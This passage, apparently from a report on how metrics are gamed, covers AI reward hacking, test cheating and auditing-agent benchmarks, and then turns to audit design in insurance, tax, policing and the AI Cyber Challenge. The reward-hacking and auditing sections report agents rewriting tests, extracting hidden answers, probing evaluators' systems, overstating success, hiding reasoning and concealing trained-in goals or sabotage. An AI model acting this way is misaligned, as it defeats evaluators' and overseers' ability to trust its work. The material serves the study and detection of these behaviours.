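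| Identifying a program's author | Programmers reused personal templates, including code that did nothing | Accuracy fell by 48% without the unused code, but only by 6–7% after retraining |
| Detecting a network attack | The attack caused an obvious change in traffic | Counting packets caught 99.6% of attack traffic, the neural network 88% |

In the Android experiment, a link to Google Play was one of the five most useful signs that an app was harmless, so the system had partly learned to tell app stores apart. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one, but the share of malicious apps that the system missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%.

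Nothing suggests that these researchers were gaming their results. Arp and colleagues asked 135 of the papers' authors for comments, and all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the errors. The retrained authorship systems show that a method can still work after somebody finds the shortcut and retrains the system. But a vendor that made the same mistakes could, in good faith, advertise a recall that its customers would not get.

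A later review, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), found a similar problem in five years of research on finding software flaws with machine learning. In nine in ten papers, the task was to decide whether a single function, a small block of code, contained a security flaw. In almost all cases, nobody can decide this without knowing how the rest of the program uses the function. A system that scores highly on such a test must therefore rely at least partly on something else.

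*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each paper had at least one of nine errors, and the papers' researchers discussed only 16% of the errors they made. In 65% of the papers, test data had, or probably had, leaked into training. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked a fifth of the test data, the F1 score, which combines hit rate and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.1. Fifteen papers used, or probably used, labels written by a language model without checking them further. The two reviews looked for different errors, so comparing them can't establish whether the field has improved.

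### Over-optimisation

Classifiers copy labels, whereas reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error. A program scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the system finds an unintended and undesirable way to score highly. In an early example that Rogero recounts, a virtual boat circled endlessly to collect bonus points and never finished its race. Gaming, unlike distorted optimisation, requires knowing that a method does not serve the goal, and it is debatable whether software can know this.

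*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how metric gaming develops as optimisation gets stronger. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Checking those predictions against real people takes many ratings, so the experiment used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained other reward models to imitate the gold one, then optimised answers for the imitations' scores. At first both the gold and imitation scores rose, but with more optimisation the gold score fell while the imitation scores kept rising.

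The simplest method is to generate *n* answers and keep the one the imitation rates highest. The gain in the gold score then follows

gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant *α* is how fast the gold score improves at first, and *β* is how fast the imitation's errors catch up. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

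| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

A person writing a case report would never get past the first few rows, but software might. Reinforcement learning can move a system far from its starting point without generating millions of answers to each question.

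Better reward models postpone the decline, but the benefit grows slowly with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined ten settings with 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers for training. The highest gain in the gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Across that 500-fold range, the square root rises by only 40%. In both experiments the gold score came from a model, so neither measured how far real people's opinions would have fallen.

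### Passing the test without doing the task

Systems may game automated tests as well as predicted opinions, even though a program either passes or fails. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined this in *ImpossibleBench*, using language-model agents, which are models that can run programs and edit files by themselves. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a test might require 3 when the correct answer was 2. The agents were told to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions.

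GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of 349 realistic tasks when one test had a wrong answer, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems in which one test had a wrong answer. Some agents changed the tests, and others wrote code that satisfied the tests without following the instructions. The tasks offered no honest way to pass, so these figures do not measure how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary work.

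On short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated on 33%. On realistic tasks, letting agents hand the work back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but worsened performance on normal tasks.

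In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had less success than *ImpossibleBench* in using instructions to reduce cheating. According to Rogero, METR's test model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts, whether or not it was asked not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The strict wording in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked better because it told agents what to do instead of cheating, but the models and tasks also differed.

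A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, which is METR's usual method, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. (OpenAI had to approve the publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

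The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found the same behaviour in simulated hacking tasks with rules about which systems a model may attack. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes broke the rules or tried to. When asked afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly, and a model attempting it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI counted cheating with an automated monitor that may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

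It is unclear whether stronger models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, and Rogero lists studies with conflicting results. Training seems to matter, since it reinforces whatever scores well. Rogero reports that after some models exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems, OpenAI revoked their access, fixed the flaws and continued to train them. In July 2026 these models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

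### AI investigators

Developers now use similar agents to look for software flaws, triage security alerts, and examine AI models for hidden faults. The best evidence about how well these agents investigate comes from the last use, because researchers can plant a fault in a model and then check whether the agent finds it.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents that audit AI models. The first investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which three of four human teams had identified earlier. Working alone, the agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The second agent wrote tests for particular faults, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the fault from models without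 it. The third found seven of ten planted faults, though a person still had to read the many conversations it flagged.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used the hidden-goal puzzle both to develop and to test the first agent. This is close to the training error that Arp and colleagues found in most security papers, and it makes the 42% a less reliable guide to other models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark with far more cases, contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its fault. It succeeded if a judge, also a language model, decided that any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated varied pieces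 of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. For the models with the most resistant training, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

Some tools made the results worse. One gave the agent summaries of another program's investigation, and success fell to 31%. Agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half pursued suspicions from the summaries that the other agents almost never raised.

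### Scoring an investigator's findings

*AuditBench* measures something close to recall and almost ignores false accusations. Suppose an agent uses all ten guesses in each of 100 runs and succeeds in 58. If each successful run contains one correct guess, only 58 of its 1,000 guesses are right, or about 6%. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that some of the other 942 may describe real faults that the base model already had, but those don't count toward the score. This scoring can be reasonable for comparing tools, but a company that used the 58% to decide how far to trust the agent's accusations would be badly misled.

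*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an automated auditor that looks for defects in AI benchmarks, and scored it in a similar way. A language model compared each finding with a list of 24 defects that experts had already identified. It judged only whether the finding and the listed defect had the same cause, so a finding that matched nothing on the list could be a mistake or a new discovery. The score also depended on which model was the judge. When three models judged the same findings, the auditor's recall for exact matches was 83%, 79% and 71%. When partial matches also counted, recall was at least 96% with all three. A manual check found no wrong matches among those behind the main result, but this does not show whether the unmatched findings were valid.

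Rewarding the number of findings makes a judge's errors more serious. Suppose an agent earns a point for each software flaw that a judge accepts, and the judge accepts 90% of real flaws and 5% of false ones. If the agent submits 20 real flaws, it earns 18 points on average. If it also submits 1,000 false ones, it averages 68 points, but only 26% of the accepted findings are real. Further training would favour whatever kind of false finding the judge accepts most often, so the 5% acceptance rate for false findings would probably rise. This is the same over-optimisation that the earlier curve shows for a reward model.

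In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as judges to look for cheating in records of agents' work. The judges caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the realistic tasks. In one case, an agent explained its wrong solution as a way to keep older software working, and the judge believed it. It is unclear whether the agent was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task, but the judge's mistake would have earned it the same reward either way.

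Averaging can hide accurate judgements. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each model, scored them and wrote a report. The report and the average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had almost always recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but the conversations containing sabotage were too few to affect an average over thousands. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so a subtler one could be harder to catch.

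### Laboratory evidence and deployed systems

None of these experiments tested an agent that investigates insurance fraud or crime, and most used tasks or faults that researchers had made up. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because it comes from training on a single theme. Impossible tasks probably lead to more cheating than ordinary tasks do.

There is some evidence from real use. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined records of programmers' sessions with coding agents and found that the agents often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work, with severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. Anthropic's auditing agents examined Claude 4 models before release and found behaviour that the company then described publicly. So agents can be useful as well as unreliable, but neither example shows what happens when an agency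 pays or trains an investigator by the number of cases it closes.

For deployed detection systems, the evidence is much stronger for bad labels and bad rules than for reward hacking. Michigan's software made thousands of false findings because people gave it a bad rule, and the tax-audit models favoured easily predicted errors because of what researchers trained them to predict. Neither failure required the system to find a way around a test. Showing that an AI fraud investigator is hacking its reward would require evidence from its own cases, and the laboratory results are a good reason to look for that evidence.

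That search is also easier with software than in an office. A detective who knows the answer to a test case cannot take the test again, and a police force cannot rerun last year's triage to see the effect of a different target. But Anthropic can start many copies of an agent from exactly the same point. Sheshadri and colleagues ran more than 11,000 investigations this way, 16 for each combination of model and tools. METR could recalculate its result under three different rules because it had a record of every attempt.

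AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and Rogero reports that training a model to avoid suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. Records of what an agent did are therefore safer evidence than its explanations. AISI's staff read these records for every capability result they publish, with help from automated monitors.

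Rerunning a test also requires the same version of the software. Evertz and colleagues asked several versions of GPT-4 which posts in a single set were hateful. Between a version from June 2023 and one from January 2024, the hit rate (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) rose from 87% to 96%, while recall (the share of hateful posts that were flagged) fell from 82% to 41%. An office that checked only the hit rate would have seen only an improvement.

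## Designing measures that are harder to game

An office that tracked recall as well as the hit rate would have noticed the change in GPT-4's results at once. Other designs make gaming less worthwhile or harder to plan, but each has drawbacks.

### Pairing hit rate with recall

Two measures work well as a pair when the easy way to raise one lowers the other. For example, a vendor serving the insurer with 1,000 frauds among 1,000,000 claims might try two tricks.

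| What the system flags | Alerts | Frauds caught | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious claims, as before | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Only the most obvious frauds | 50 | 48 | 96% | 4.8% |
| Every claim | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

Each trick sharply lowers one of the two figures. The insurer should keep the two figures separate, because a simple average would rank the working system last, at 49% against 50% for each trick. A contract could instead reward the hit rate only while recall stays above 80%.

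Recall is the expensive part to measure. The system missed 100 frauds among 989,110 unflagged claims, or about one in 9,900. If the insurer investigated 1,000 of those claims at random, it would have a 90% chance of finding no fraud and would learn very little. The measures also need sound definitions. For example, a second figure based on New York's count of gunshot alerts would have had the same fault as the first.

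### Leaving some investigations to chance

An insurer can learn more from the same effort by selecting claims at random but giving suspicious ones a higher chance of selection. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose making each claim's chance of investigation proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim with a predicted probability of 40% is then eight times as likely to be investigated as one with 5%, but any claim can still be selected.

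If the insurer's scores are right on average, about 900 of its 1,000 investigations would still go to alerts, because the alerts contain nine tenths of the fraud. It would find about 74 frauds, compared with 83 if it drew all 1,000 cases at random from the alerts. The loss would be larger for an insurer that can rank its alerts well.

In return, the insurer has some chance of discovering that its model underrates a ring of clinics. In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, always investigating the top-scoring claims could leave the model permanently wrong, while the random method appeared to learn the right answer. They also prove that the insurer can update its model as if it had chosen claims purely at random, provided its choices depend only on data it has already recorded. Investigators who act on unrecorded hunches would break that condition.

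Tax agencies must also estimate how much tax goes unpaid, which is another reason to audit at random. The IRS has used about 15,000 random audits a year for this estimate and separate audits to collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. Its method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted underpayment and samples more heavily from the high groups. To estimate unpaid tax, it then divides each audit's result by the return's chance of selection.

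Suppose 100 of 1,000 returns look risky, and the agency audits 50 of them and nine of the other 900. The risky returns understate tax by $2,000 on average and the others by $100. A plain average of the 59 audits gives about $1,710 per return, which is far too high. Counting each risky return twice and each of the others 100 times gives

(50 × 2 × $2,000 + 9 × 100 × $100) / 1,000 = $290,

which is correct. But if just one of the nine happened to owe an extra $5,000, the estimate would jump to $790.

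Henderson and colleagues tried several methods on IRS records from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and repeating the exercise 20 times.

| How the method chooses audits | Tax found | Bias in estimated underpayment | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, plus a small random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
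| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in revenue among the top three rows are within the margin of error, so a little randomness cost almost no revenue. Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bin sampling because public agencies often need unbiased estimates. For a single year, though, the method in the second row would usually give a more accurate estimate. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, is about 10%, against 31% for adaptive bin sampling. More audits would narrow the spread, so a larger agency might reasonably choose adaptive bin sampling.

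Random audits mostly burden honest people. More than half of the fully random audits found nothing worth collecting, which is a good reason to keep the random share small and the audits as painless as possible.

### Weighting by harm

Recall counts a padded $400 claim and a $400,000 fraud equally. An insurer can correct this by weighting each fraud by the money at stake, but police need another unit. In 2016, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, with Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud, published the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights each crime by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines set as the starting point for a first offender. A murder counts for 5,475 days, or 15 years. For crimes that usually lead to a fine, the index uses the number of days someone would have to work at the minimum wage to pay it.

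The index measures crime, but a force could apply the same weights to its clearance rate. Suppose two districts each record 100 shop thefts, weighted at two days each, and ten robberies, weighted at 365 days each.

| | Thefts solved | Robberies solved | Ordinary clearance rate | Harm-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 60 | 0 | 55% | 3% |
| District B | 10 | 5 | 14% | 48% |

Weighting crimes by harm removes the reward for solving many trivial crimes, but it increases the incentive to mislabel crimes. If District B recorded its five unsolved robberies as thefts, its ordinary clearance rate would stay the same but its harm-weighted rate would rise to 91%. Rare crimes also make the weighted rate volatile, since a single murder counts as much as 15 robberies.

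A more basic problem is that a weighted index is still a single number. Somebody has to decide that one robbery equals 182 thefts, and a force that wants a higher score will look for the easiest way to get one. But some single numbers are much better than others, as Gibbons's model shows. The sensible compromise is to publish the parts alongside the total and set a minimum for each, so that a force can't make up for ignoring burglary by doing well on robbery. This makes forces harder to rank, which some managers will see as a drawback.

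### Subtracting reversals

An accusation that fails on appeal should not count as a success. A contract can make each finding provisional and require repayment if a reviewer reverses it. But as with WISeR, repayment alone leaves wrongful findings profitable on average, so deterring them requires a further penalty.

Let *g* be the payment for a finding, *d* the chance that a wrongful one is reversed, and *L* an extra penalty on reversal. A wrongful finding is worth

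*g*(1 − *d*) − *L*·*d*,

which is negative only if *L* is greater than *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*. If a quarter of wrongful findings are reversed, the penalty must be more than three times the payment. If people challenged wrongful findings as rarely as providers appealed against Medicare's Recovery Auditors, and won as often, *d* would be about 2.6% and the penalty would have to exceed 37 payments.

A penalty that large would ruin an auditor for a few honest mistakes, so the auditor would probably stop making difficult findings, including correct ones. Raising *d* is kinder and probably more effective. If independent reviewers re-examined a random tenth of all findings and caught 90% of the wrongful ones in that sample, the necessary penalty would fall to about eight payments.

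Subtracting reversals also delays the figures until appeals are decided, and it gives an agency a new reason to fight appeals it should lose or to settle them quietly.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had to solve several of these problems at once when it designed the AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, software from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and fixing flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws.

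The scoring formula in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held in 2016, multiplied availability, security and evaluation, according to the blog post *the only winning move*. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor who simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have come third. Patching could take a service offline and reduce the availability score, which probably explains why doing nothing would have scored so well.

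Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), doing nothing earned nothing. The score for each challenge was

score = *A* × (proofs + patches + assessments + bundles).

| Submission | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw (an input that reliably crashes the program) | 2*τ* | 0 |
| Patch that fixes a flaw and passes the tests | 6*τ* | 0 |
| Verdict on somebody else's report of a flaw | 1*τ* | 0 |
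| Bundle linking a proof to its patch | Half their combined points | The same amount subtracted |

Bundles that also included an outside report could earn up to three more points. The time multiplier *τ* falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the course of the challenge:

*τ* = 0.5 + time left / (2 × total time).

The scoring rewards speed without requiring haste. Testing a patch for another tenth of the available time lowers the score by 0.3 points, so at the halfway mark the extra testing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about seven percentage points.

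The accuracy multiplier *A* depends on *r*, the share of a team's counted submissions to that challenge that were accurate:

*A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

DARPA (2023) said the multiplier was meant to penalise teams for "spamming guesses into the system". To see how well this works, suppose a careful team proves, patches and bundles three flaws halfway through a challenge. It earns 3 × 1.5 for the proofs, 3 × 4.5 for the patches and 3 × 3 for the bundles, for a total of 27 points. A second team does the same but also submits speculative patches, one of which fixes a fourth flaw.

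| | Careful team | 15 wrong guesses | 50 wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate submissions | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Points before the multiplier | 27 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy *r* | 100% | 40% | 17% |
| Multiplier *A* | 1 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Final score | 27 | 27.4 | 16.3 |

Submitting a huge number of guesses is a bad strategy, but a moderate number can raise a team's score. The second team still gains if it submits up to 15 wrong patches to find one right one. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, states that any false submissions "significantly degrade the overall score", but having one wrong submission in ten lowers the score by only about 0.01%. The multiplier may have worked partly because teams overestimated the penalty.

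It also has no effect on a team with no points to lose. A team that has found no flaws in a challenge scores zero whether it submits nothing or 100 wrong patches. If its 101st patch is right, the team gains about 0.2 points, but real maintainers would still have to read all 101.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 32% of the team Theori's patches in the final were accurate, and that the multiplier lowered its score by 16.3 points. This moved Theori from second place to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. The paper attributes the low accuracy mainly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, which look more like a poor strategy than an attempt to cheat. Most of the gap between teams, however, came from differences in whose software kept running. So even a carefully designed score can be a poor guide to the ability a buyer cares about.

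### Secret, random and late-chosen measures

DARPA published its formulas in advance and banned teams from exploiting them, but admitted that it could not rule out loopholes. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several ways to find loopholes early or make them less useful.

The easiest way to make a measure harder to game is to imagine, before it takes effect, how somebody would game it. DARPA also tested its competition's scoring rules in a semifinal, where a team could earn points for a patch only if it had first proved the flaw itself. This put teams that were better at fixing flaws than finding them at a disadvantage, and the final dropped the requirement. British police forces rapidly adopted AI investigation tools before the College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) set out to develop standard measures for them.

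Keeping a measure secret stops people from aiming at it. This works best for a measure that an agency uses once. Over time, staff can work out the measure from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on it have a reason to leak it. Secrecy also fails if people don't understand the underlying goal, because they then don't know what to work toward.

Under randomisation, everybody knows the possible measures but not which one will count. Suppose an investigator can raise one of four measures by 20 points by neglecting the other three, each of which falls by ten. If the raised measure is certain to count, the investigator gains 20 points. If the agency instead draws one of the four at random at the end of the year, the investigator loses 2.5 points on average (20/4 − 3 × 10/4 = −2.5). However, a good investigator may have an unlucky draw and reasonably feel cheated.

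Specification after the fact means deciding part of the measure after the work is done. An agency might announce that an outside panel will discard any figure that appears to have been manipulated. This discourages manipulation, but it delays feedback and gives the panel power it could abuse. Manheim suggests limiting the panel's discretion to parts of the measure, such as the weights.

Diversification adds measures. It reduces the pressure to neglect what the original measure left out, but the agency has to work out how people could game each new one. It also makes priorities less clear to staff who are trying to do the right thing.

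Computer security specialists have long argued about whether measures should be public. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knew how it worked. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but argue that relying on secrecy creates false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding faults. Similarly, critics in New York could identify the flaw in the formula in a gunshot detection contract only because auditors had published the formula.

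Publishing everything would be a mistake too, because fraudsters would stay just below any threshold they knew about. A good compromise is to do as cryptographers do and publish the method but keep the key secret. The insurer can publish how it calculates recall and how many closed cases it will reinvestigate, without revealing which cases until it has selected them. Vendors can then dispute the method without knowing which cases to prepare in advance.

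### Several independent checks

A single check on claimed successes may be easy to fool, but several weak ones can be strong together. Suppose each check catches a false claim with probability at least *s*. The claim gets past one check with probability at most 1 − *s*. If the checks are independent, so that passing one makes a false claim no more likely to pass another, the probabilities multiply, and the share of false claims that escape all *K* checks is at most

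(1 − *s*)^*K*.

With *s* = 0.5 and *K* = 3, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) uses this bound to argue for judging AI agents with several checks.

The bound limits the share of false claims that escape detection, but it doesn't directly limit how many accepted claims are false. If an agent submits 100 true claims and 900 false ones, about 112 false claims get through, and more than half of the accepted claims are false. Su applies the bound to the share of claimed successes that are false, which doesn't follow unless something also limits how many false claims the agent makes.

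Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose each check still catches half of all false claims, but a fifth of all false claims are a kind that no check can catch.

| Number of checks | Escape if checks are independent | Escape with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

Adding checks cannot bring the share below 20%. An agency that tested each check separately would find 50% in both cases, so it would have no warning.

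Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents patch software flaws from the competition, then checked whether each patched program compiled, ran without crashing on the input that had crashed it before, and passed its ordinary tests. Experts read the patches that passed all three checks and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing its cause. Others changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests did not cover. More tests of the same kind would probably have missed many of these errors, but a person who understood the code could see them.

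If an insurer has three AI models read the same case file, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because a convincing forged invoice may fool all of them. Calling the clinic's supposed patients is a much more independent check, though a slower one.

### Banning the number

Another option is to forbid managers to use the measure. In 1998 Congress barred the IRS from judging enforcement staff by results such as tax collected, property seized or fraud referrals made, and from setting quotas for these results. Managers can still assess whether an employee showed good judgement in a particular case, and they must rate every employee on fair treatment of taxpayers. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to pay a fixed wage when the unmeasured part of a job is essential.

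The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), checks compliance every year. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) lists 12 violations of the ban for fiscal year 2021, 13 for 2022 and 7 for 2023. TIGTA found none for 2024 after searching 3,598 staff appraisals for risky phrases and reading the 441 documents that contained them.

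These numbers are small for an agency with about 37,000 employees under the ban, but the 2024 review covered only three units, which employ roughly a tenth of them, and left out the division that employs half. A search of written appraisals would also miss a manager who mentioned a target in conversation. Managers must certify each quarter that they have obeyed the ban, and 17 missed at least one certificate, though the IRS says its policies allow late ones.

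The ban protects taxpayers from employees who might seize property to earn a promotion, but the agency can still use results to direct whole programmes. TIGTA (2025) reports that the IRS has monitored productivity measures in its large-business division to ensure that it examines the most productive returns. This may be sensible, but it can put pressure for results on staff through the cases they receive. The ban also did not prevent the racial disparities in tax audits, which did not depend on employee appraisals.

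### When targets work

Some targets appear to do more good than harm, which is a reason not to ban them all. The best-known evidence comes from English hospitals. From 2001 the government published annual star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of the worst hospitals risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming.

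Bevan and Hood also found a good deal of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside because the four-hour limit for emergency care began only when patients came through the door. At an eye hospital in Bristol, targets for new patients led to delays in follow-up appointments, and a senior doctor estimated that at least 25 people had lost some of their sight as a result. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but in a survey of patients the figure was 77%.

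That survey figure is the same as the official one for 2002. This is weak evidence that the whole improvement existed only in the reported figures, because the two numbers come from different methods and patients may not remember their waits exactly. Waiting times for planned operations provide better evidence. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime of published ratings and threats to managers, and found that the English policy did shorten long waits.

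Targets can therefore be worthwhile even when some people game them, if the real improvement is large and the neglected work is not too important. Here the starting point was poor, and almost everybody agreed that shorter waits were better. The four-hour limit also set an acceptable standard instead of requiring the shortest possible wait. Manheim recommends such limits because they reduce the pressure to go to extremes, though he warns that people then tend to aim exactly at the limit.

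Candidates for targets in detection work include how quickly an insurer answers an honest claimant and how soon police tell a victim that they have closed the case. The person waiting knows how long the wait was and can contradict the official figure, as the hospital patients did. A target for the hit rate is riskier because the victims of a missed fraud may never find out about it.

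## Auditing for distorted results

Few people have the evidence to contradict an insurer that reports a high hit rate or a police force that reports few rapes, so auditors have to produce it themselves. They can reopen cases, find a second source for the same figure, plant test cases, or look for patterns that honest work seldom produces.

### Reopening cases at random

The most direct method is to have competent reviewers judge a random sample of cases again. The auditor draws the sample from a complete list of cases, gives the reviewers the evidence without the original decisions, and counts how often they disagree with those decisions. An insurer should do this separately for closed cases, alerts that staff rejected at triage, and claims that scored too low to raise an alert, because good results in one group don't predict good results in the others. U.S. Bank tested only the alerts just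 below its cut-off, but that was enough to expose the problem there.

Suppose a share *q* of the closed cases is wrong. One random case is right with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* random cases are all right with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of cases an auditor must reopen to be 95% sure of seeing at least one error:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

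Estimating the share takes many more cases. For a margin of error *m*, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *m*².

| Share wrongly closed | Cases needed to see at least one | Cases needed to estimate the share to within a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 865 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,825 |
| 2% | 149 | 4,706 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,508 |

An auditor who reopens 149 cases and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%. Finding one wrong case shows that errors happen, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 3.7%.

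The police inspectorate for England and Wales, then called HMIC and now HMICFRS, used this method on a large scale. For its report *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), inspectors checked 6,880 reports of crime from all 43 forces and found that police had failed to record 19% of them and 33% of the violent crimes. They also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 that cancelled records of rape.

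Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* reports that 80.5% of crimes were recorded in 2014, with a margin of error of two percentage points. A simple random sample of 6,880 reports would have had a margin of less than one point, but HMIC's inspectors sampled each police force separately, which probably made the combined estimate less precise. Each force contributed about 160 reports, which gives a margin of roughly six points at best, so HMIC warned that its figures for individual forces were not fully reliable.

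Local checks are often smaller still. Devon and Cornwall PCC's *How effectively do the police record crime* (2025), a paper from the area's elected police commissioner, describes two samples of 50 cases each, in which police had missed four crimes in total. That suggests an error rate between about 1% and 10%. The force plans to use an AI application to record crimes more consistently. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in errors from 4% to 2%, it would need to check about 1,100 cases before the change and 1,100 after.

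A high error rate does not prove that the errors were deliberate. HMIC looked for hard evidence that police had dishonestly manipulated records under pressure to perform, and found relatively little. It mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. But Channel 4 News (2014) reported that a fifth of the 8,600 officers and staff who answered HMIC's survey had recently felt pressure not to record certain crimes, and several forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past. People seldom put this kind of pressure in writing, so the extent of gaming remains unknown.

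The statistics regulator withdrew the police figures' official accreditation earlier in 2014, before HMIC reported, partly because of previous inspections, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*. By 2025, HMICFRS's *How effectively do police record crime* put the share of crimes recorded at 94.8%, though more than 280,000 crimes still went unrecorded in a year, according to the BBC's *More than 280,000 crimes unrecorded last year, watchdog finds*. Better recording can make police performance look worse. Going from 80.5% to 94.8% raises recorded crime by 18% even if the number of offences stays the same, and if police solve none of the newly recorded crimes, the clearance rate falls by about 15%.

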